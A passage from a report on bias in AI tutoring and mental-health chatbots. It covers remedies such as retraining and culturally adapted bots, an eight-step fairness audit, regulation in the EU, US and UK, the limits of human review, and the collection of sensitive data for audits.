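The remedy also reduces privacy. One of the study's example records lists a 72% attendance rate and two disciplinary incidents. A family might object more to sharing these details with a software company than to sharing a label. Such records can also make the model's answer unfair if they reflect earlier unfairness, for instance if teachers reported one group of students more readily for the same behaviour.

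In the Amazon team's test of emotional understanding, irrelevant user profiles made some models less accurate. A tool therefore needs only the facts relevant to its decision. A counselling tool may need a student's grades to recommend a course, while a feedback tool can usually work from the essay and the assignment alone.

### Training for better teaching or support

Retraining changes the model itself, so its effects don't depend on someone writing the right prompt. *EduFair-Bench* allows a direct comparison because it tests both Qwen2.5 7B and TutorRL 7B, a version retrained to make it a better teacher. The retraining used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. The table shows the average size of the gap between student groups on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1.

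| Gap | Qwen2.5 7B | TutorRL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of corrections, physics | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Tone of corrections, chemistry | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Giving away answers, chemistry | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Addressing mistakes, physics | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Addressing mistakes, maths | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| All teaching measures, by first language, maths | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Gaps by first language also grew in physics and chemistry. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training shifts bias from one behaviour to another rather than removing it. This is plausible because a reward for good teaching overall doesn't necessarily penalise a tutor for teaching one group better. But several of the changes are only 0.06 or 0.07, and chance could produce gaps of about 0.1 on this measure. The comparison supports this conclusion less strongly than it supports the claim that training a tutor to teach well doesn't guarantee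 fairness.

Developers can also train a model on support that people have found useful. In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,455 posts from Reddit's mental health communities. For each post, GPT-4.1 combined the community's comments into a preferred reply and wrote a deliberately poor one, which might dismiss the person's feelings or offer misguided cheerfulness. The researchers trained three small models to imitate the preferred replies, then used preference training to make the models more likely to produce the preferred reply than the poor one.

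The researchers measured the effect as the share of a model's advice that closely matched what Reddit users had recommended in similar cases. Imitation raised this share from 0.30 to 0.47 for Qwen and from 0.32 to 0.50 for Gemma. The gain for MediPhi, a medical model, was small and not statistically significant. Preference training added almost nothing.

The benefits of the training varied between communities, and it also changed the kind of advice the models gave. Before training, they mostly suggested ways to calm down or see the problem differently, whatever the post was about. Afterwards, they favoured practical steps and gave less emotional advice. Yet about 70% of the test posts expressed a need for emotional coping and only 35% for practical coping, with some expressing both. Training that brings a model's answers closer to a community's can therefore make them less suited to what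 many members asked for.

The communities in this study formed around problems such as trauma or psychosis, so the results don't show whether the training narrows gaps by race or sexuality. The training could even reproduce such gaps, because Reddit users' replies were less empathetic to posters whom GPT-4 classified as Black. Developers could use preference training more directly by pairing two replies to the same post and marking the one that blames the writer's identity as worse. They would have to check that the model had not learned to avoid mentioning identity altogether.

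### Chatbots adapted to a culture

Some developers build a chatbot for one population so it doesn't have to guess each user's background. *An AI-Powered Culturally Aware Chatbot for Stress Detection and Wellness Support* (2026) presents Sukoon, a chatbot for university students in Pakistan. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) adapts cognitive behavioural therapy using ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises people's ties to one another. The adapted model uses familiar metaphors, plain language and spiritual elements that fit the user's beliefs. It also replaces terms such as "anxiety" with everyday descriptions of what a person feels.

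The developers of the ubuntu model argue that these changes help users feel recognised and respected. Choosing such an app is also different from having a general assistant infer a user's culture from their name. But members of a culture differ, and a secular student in Lahore might find spiritual advice as unhelpful as the invented nurse found the paragraph about prejudice, so an adapted chatbot still has to let people decline such features.

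### Letting users correct the chatbot

A chatbot can avoid some wrong assumptions by saying it is unsure and asking the person. Goel and colleagues recommend this when the link between identity and distress is unclear, and say the person's own account should take priority over generalisations about their group. Asking takes time, which matters most in a crisis. In that situation, the clinician's prompt limits the chatbot to asking whether the person is safe and can contact someone.

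Users can correct a chatbot's assumptions about them only if those assumptions are visible. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, which displays a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and other traits. One version also lets the user change them. In the user study, the estimates for men became more accurate as the conversation went on, but those for women barely improved. The system often got women's gender or education level wrong.

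The people who would benefit most from such a display may therefore have to correct it the most. Someone in distress may also not want to check the chatbot's guesses about them, or to see that it has classified them as poorly educated. Letting users mark personal details as irrelevant to the current conversation would demand less of them.

Affected groups can also help before a chatbot is released. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a method for testing health chatbots with the communities that will use them. Users and medical experts contribute, and community members judge replies from three models against their own experience and concerns. A language model also scores the replies. Community members might notice a condescending paragraph that would pass an ordinary safety test.

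The autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed were divided over chatbots' cautious social advice, so a fixed rule based on the majority's preference would still have been wrong for some of them.

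## Audits, rules and human oversight

A remedy for biased replies can help one group but fail another. The clinician's prompt that Goel and colleagues tested reduced unsupported explanations overall but slightly increased them for disabled users of one model. Only an audit of the finished product, which documents how it behaves against a stated standard, can find such a problem. Some laws now push schools and health services towards such tests. But most chatbot laws concern disclosure and suicide risk, and none of the rules described below limits how much the quality of replies may differ between groups.

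### How to audit a deployed chatbot

An adequate audit has eight steps:

1. Choose the harms and the groups. For an essay feedback tool, the main harm might be missing criticism of a student's argument. The groups should include disabled students and English learners as well as racial groups.
2. Build paired tests that vary labels, names and dialects, and add tests based on real conversations, used with consent.
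3. Check the scoring. Clinicians or teachers should score a sample of replies without seeing the model judge's scores. People from the groups concerned should do the same.
4. Set the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results, in units that a teacher or clinician can interpret, such as missed criticisms per 100 essays.
5. Test the whole product, including its system prompt, stored memory, safety filters and any student records it receives.
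6. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, the instructions or the information about users.
7. Publish the methods, the sample sizes and the results for each group, including the results that show no difference.
8. Fix what failed, run the same tests again and tell the schools or clinics that use the product.

Checking the judge is difficult when the fault is rare. If 2% of replies blame distress on the user's identity, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six. In their audit of psychiatric advice, Flathers and colleagues had two people independently code the same 300 replies, which included extra examples of the rarer kinds of answer. The coders could see which treatments the judge had found but not how it had classified them.

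A strict limit also needs a large test. Suppose a company accepts a gap of at most 0.5 percentage points in how often its support bot blames distress on identity, and the true rate is 1% in both groups. With 2,000 replies per group, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, so the test couldn't show that the bot met the limit, even though there is no true gap. With 10,000 per group, the margin is about 0.3 points, and the test usually could. Tests of this size are feasible, since Goel and colleagues collected 41,824 replies from each of six models.

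Audits need to test the deployed chatbot as well as its underlying model. Young and Matthews found that a model's decisions could change with its settings, and they recommend testing every configuration that an organisation deploys. Flathers and colleagues sent their questions directly to the models without a system prompt, so their results don't show how a particular app would answer. Testing single replies can also miss problems that develop over a conversation. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) describes an evaluation of 810 whole conversations, using a clinical framework, which found that chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities.

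Repeating the audit matters because a product can change without its owner doing anything. Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested were fixed, dated versions. Developers could update some of the others without notice, so a school's feedback tool might behave differently in March than when the school tested it in September.

### One-off reviews and living audits

Flathers and colleagues call their project a *living audit*. They froze the first version of their treatment lists before testing, and will add any new treatments the models mention to the next version. They also saved far more data than they analysed, because nobody can test a model after its company retires it.

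Experts disagree about the best treatment for many patients, so this audit has no set of correct answers that a product could pass by matching. It can show that a model's advice has changed or depends on who is asking. Young and Matthews are similarly careful about their opioid results, which they describe as "no detected difference, not proof of none". A company would be misusing either audit if it advertised the results as certification that its product is fair.

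Regulators usually have to decide on a product before it goes on sale. At a public meeting in November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its advisers how to evaluate a generative therapy device. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT argued that a one-time review can't keep up with tools that update constantly, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). They wanted the agency to require an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test each model. Their method uses simulated users, which avoids exposing real patients' conversations. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* also proposes independent evaluators and access for outside auditors.

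Other speakers doubted that monitoring after release would be enough. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a US think tank, said it was nearly impossible to evaluate a constantly changing system, especially for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted developers to examine changes in behaviour before approval. He also warned that a company could use FDA authorisation to defend itself when harmed users seek compensation.

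These positions are partly compatible. A regulator could require an audit before release and leave the interface open afterwards so that outsiders could repeat the tests. Abrams's objection would still apply if the company could treat the first result as permanent approval.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a comparison between groups of students, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Education is among the fields covered (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

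The Act classes an education system as high-risk if it is meant to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in tests. Evaluating outcomes includes using them to steer a student's learning, so the category probably covers a tutor that grades answers and chooses the next lesson. A tool that only drafts comments for a teacher is more likely to be exempt, because the Act excludes some preparatory tasks unless they involve profiling people.

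Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to reduce them, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also state in their instructions to buyers, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for specific groups. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring developers to compare quality across groups. The Act doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable, and the tone of a chatbot's comment on an essay may not count as performance.

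Systems on the market before the deadline generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private school could therefore keep using an older feedback tool for years without these protections.

The ban on inferring emotions in schools took effect in February 2025. The 2026 amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the information site euaiact.com. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and the European Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An AI tutor that used a webcam to detect boredom would break the rule, but one that inferred frustration from a student's typed messages generally would not. The ban does not require anyone to compare groups.

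Makers of general assistants and companion bots have lighter duties. They must make sure users know the chatbot is a machine, but the Act's high-risk list does not include emotional support as such. A support chatbot that counts as a medical device could face stricter rules. High-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028 to comply.

### Federal rules in the United States

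The FDA has no specific requirements for generative mental health devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is explicitly not guidance and sets no rules. Formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

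The paper considers how much a device directs the user and how serious a wrong answer would be. It makes the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, even if another company supplies the language model. The FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect changes to that model, for example through contracts that require notice. Digital Health Insights reports that the paper suggests periodic retesting, because performance can drift when the patients or the model change. These measures would help an auditor looking for bias, but they do not yet require companies to report results by group.

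The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists bias among the risks the agency's advisers identified, along with hallucinations and changes in data over time, and recommends that trial participants reflect real patients. But a company could recruit the right proportion of Black patients and still publish only the average improvement, without comparing groups. At the committee's 2024 meeting, one member wanted explicit requirements for equitable performance after release, according to MedTech Dive. An FDA official at the meeting said the agency had rejected products because their performance data did not represent patients adequately, so unrepresentative data can affect a decision even without a rule about chatbots.

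Civil rights law applies more broadly, but mostly to the institution using the chatbot. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Title IX covers sex discrimination in education, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers disability. Most American schools and hospitals receive federal money. A company that sells a companion app directly to the public usually does not, so these laws may not apply to it.

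The difference between paired tests and comparisons of real use also matters legally. If a school's software gives a student less criticism because his record lists him as Hispanic, that looks like different treatment by race, although a court might still ask whether anyone intended it. If the software serves a group worse because of the dialect its members use or the topics they usually raise, the claim is closer to *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice disadvantages one group. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under Title VI for disparate impact alone. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such claims. An audit could therefore find unequal service that students have little legal power to challenge.

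A more specific federal rule applies to health care. Issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, it requires hospitals, clinics and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, disability or similar information, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. An audit would be an obvious way to do this, but the rule doesn't require one. It also covers only tools that support clinical decisions, not a general assistant that someone uses at home.

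The November 2026 GAO report creates no duties. Its key takeaways list potential harm, unproven effectiveness and evolving regulations as the main challenges, but do not mention differences in quality between groups. The report does warn buyers not to be misled by an FDA designation that two companies have advertised. The designation speeds up the review of their chatbots but does not mean the agency will authorise them.

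### State laws on therapy and companion bots

*State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app company, counts eighteen state laws on AI therapy, mental health chatbots or companion bots as of October 2026. Six concern therapy or mental health, and twelve concern companion bots. The table describes five of the earliest, all passed in 2025.

| State law | What it requires | Comparison across groups |
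|---|---|---|
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations or detect clients' emotions. | No |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Companies may not claim that AI can provide professional mental health care. Public schools may not use it to do a counsellor's or psychologist's mental health work. | No |
| Utah, HB 452 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI. The law restricts advertising and the sale of users' health data. | No, though an optional safety policy must cover discrimination |
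| California, SB 243 | Companion bots must disclose that they are AI if users could be misled. Companies must publish a suicide protocol and, from July 2027, report crisis referrals each year. | No |
| New York, companion law | Companion bots must disclose that they are not human and have a protocol for suicidal users. | No |

Utah's law comes closest to dealing with bias. A company that files a safety policy with the state and follows it gains a defence against some legal claims. The policy must describe regular testing, the involvement of licensed therapists and measures to prevent discriminatory treatment of users. Filing is optional, and the law doesn't specify how to test for discrimination.

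The crisis protocols are valuable, but they cover the part of the service where researchers have found the smallest gaps. A companion app could follow California's protocol fully and still tell a lonely immigrant that their immigration status was the problem. The state's annual reports will count crisis referrals, so they won't show such responses.

McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would leave out chatbots that many people use for support.

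### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute, but the Equality Act 2010 covers schools, health services and companies that serve the public. It bans treating someone worse because of race, sex, disability, religion, sexual orientation or another protected characteristic. It also bans practices that apply to everyone but put a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them. The Act therefore covers a feedback tool that changes its feedback when told a student's race, and one that handles writing by students from a protected group badly. It does not require routine testing for either problem.

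Public bodies also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force. A state school or NHS service that bought a chatbot could face a similar argument. The duty is probably the strongest existing legal reason in Britain to compare a chatbot's responses to different groups, although the ruling concerned policing and did not set out a standard audit.

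Rules for particular products are less demanding on this point. The medicines regulator treats software intended to diagnose or treat a mental illness as a medical device, so it needs evidence of safety and performance. The Department for Education expects suppliers of generative AI to test their products with a diverse and realistic range of users, and to test new versions before release, but this does not guarantee that suppliers will compare results between different users.

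### What developers and buyers check

OpenAI has published one study that resembles the paired part of an adequate audit. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, took real requests to ChatGPT, changed the user's name and had a language model compare the replies. They found that harmful stereotypes were rare. Few such studies use real requests, but this one tested only names, which are a weaker cue than an explicit statement of identity.

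In separate work on mental health, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that changes made with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. It did not publish results by race, sexuality or disability, so outsiders cannot tell whether every group benefited equally.

Education companies publish less, and disclosures like UPchieve's release of its check for racial bias in maths assessments are rare. Without published test prompts, repeated runs and error rates, schools have no good way to settle disputes such as the one over Annie's and Lakeesha's behaviour plans. No company seems to have published an audit that covers all eight steps for a deployed support or feedback product.

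Buyers tend to check chatbots for things other than bias. The assessment that NHS organisations use for digital products covers clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and usability and accessibility. A chatbot could pass it without anyone comparing the quality of its replies by ethnicity. In the United States, 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association has warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to manage complex AI systems. These hospitals often serve poorer patients, who are most at risk of unequal service, and they could be the buyers least able to detect it.

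A buyer without a technical team can still use the contract to require the supplier to provide test results for the complete product, give notice before changing the model and allow outsiders to run their own prompts. Before signing, a school district could also ask to see the tool's comments on 50 of the district's own essays, generated with and without the student information the tool would receive.

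### What a human reviewer can't see

Human review is a common safeguard, and it can catch dangerous advice or an obvious insult. It is much worse at detecting bias, because bias often shows only when two replies are compared, and the reviewer sees just one. A teacher who reads "Your personal story is powerful!" on a Black student's essay may not notice that anything is missing, and can't know that the tool would have asked a White student for evidence. The studies of human feedback also suggest that some teachers would have softened the comment themselves.

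Reading more replies helps only slowly. Suppose a counsellor reviews 100 replies to suicidal users with marginalised identities and 100 to majority users, and the chatbot blames distress on identity at the rates Goel and colleagues found, 1.9% and 0.2%. The counsellor would expect to find about two such replies in one set and none in the other. There is also a 15% chance of finding none among the marginalised users:

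(1 − 0.019)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15

Even a difference of two cases to none could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 replies in each group, the expected totals would be 190 and 20, which would leave little doubt that the difference was real, but no counsellor reads that many replies.

Staffing is another limit on human review. At the FDA's meeting, one adviser asked how to stop companies that are required to provide human review from understaffing it. According to the FDA's summary, Chase Chick, whose company's app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation raises concerns, replied that rules must require enough licensed staff for the number of users. If an app has 100,000 conversations a day and flags 1% of them for a five-minute review, the company needs about 83 hours of clinicians' time every day.

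Flagging also sends reviewers to the wrong cases for finding bias, because a filter for self-harm or abuse will not select a kind reply about prejudice that the user never mentioned. FDA advisers have suggested periodic reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. These measures would help more if reviewers chose some transcripts at random and recorded the kind of fault in each one, so that groups of users could be compared later.

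To give reviewers the comparison they lack, a feedback tool could generate a second set of comments for a random sample of essays, without using the student's record, and show the teacher both sets. The teacher could then judge whether the difference suited the student, which an automated test can't do well. This would take more time, so a school would probably do it for only a few essays each term.

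### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

A paired test needs no information about real users, because the auditor invents the identities. Checking real use is harder, because a company can't compare how well its chatbot serves disabled and non-disabled users unless it knows which users are disabled. People may have chosen a chatbot because they didn't have to disclose such things. Collecting this information also creates a privacy risk, since a leak linking users' names and sexuality to their conversations about suicide could do far more harm than the bias the data was meant to detect.

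Guessing users' identities from their messages avoids asking them but creates sensitive data without their knowledge. It also makes real gaps look smaller. If two groups are the same size and a fraction *e* of each is wrongly assigned to the other at random, then

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

Suppose replies to one group average 1.4 for warmth and replies to the other average 1.2. If 20% of the group labels are wrong, the observed averages are 1.36 and 1.24, so the gap appears to be 0.12 instead of 0.20. Labelling errors are rarely random. A model may identify only the disabled users who write about disability, and these users might get quite different replies from other disabled users.

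European law normally gives special protection to data about race, health, religion or sexuality, but the original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They had to restrict access to the data, could not pass it on, and had to delete it once they had corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extends the legal basis for some of this processing, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exception doesn't give companies a right to demand sensitive data from users.

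British law also allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to check whether groups receive equal treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person. This separation is sensible for chatbots too, since a model can write replies without the demographic data that an auditor uses.

US lawmakers could make the same distinction between using data to generate replies and using it for audits. In a Congressional Research Service report, Greene-Sanders (2026) lists limits on processing user data for chatbot outputs as a possible measure. Such a limit would remove some of the cues that lead to biased replies. If the law also banned using that data for audits, any remaining bias would be harder to find.

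For most companies, consent is probably the best basis for collecting data on users' backgrounds and conversations. They could recruit a panel of users who agree to report their background and share selected conversations, and have an outside organisation hold the data. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the results might not hold for everyone. A school with only two trans students also can't publish results for trans students without revealing something about those two, but a regional body could combine data from many schools.

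### Whether heavy rules would reduce access

People who can't get other help may lose something useful if regulation removes chatbots or makes them expensive. Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans for this reason in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from a US technology policy think tank. Ambrose also warns that a patchwork of state laws could complicate compliance without protecting children, and favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

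Small companies have made a similar case to the FDA. The head of one digital health company told the agency's advisers that regulatory and financial hurdles make it hard to bring products to market, and another complained about long reviews and uncertain payment. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, argued that existing rules are enough for low-risk wellness products. Zuckerman answered this kind of argument by saying that users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so a wellness label doesn't make an app low-risk.

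A ban may also fail to stop people from seeking therapy from chatbots. Illinois can stop a company from offering AI therapy, but residents can still describe their problems to a general assistant. If the law mainly removes dedicated apps, some people may use a less suitable chatbot instead of seeing a therapist. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened.

The objection is much weaker against a duty to compare groups. A paired audit needs no patients, and people can keep using the product during the audit. Four university researchers produced the roughly 250,000 replies in Goel and colleagues' audit. Human raters and tests of long conversations would add costs that would be harder for a small company to bear than for Google. Miguel Amador of the health technology company Complear Health told the FDA's advisers that shared testing facilities are already emerging in the EU. If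 such facilities kept a common set of test conversations and paid panels of clinicians, teachers and users to check the scores, each new company would not have to build its own audit from scratch.

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This might bring useful products to people sooner, but the first users would bear the risk, and many of them could have no other care. Monitoring would protect them only if the company examined results by group and had to act on what it found.
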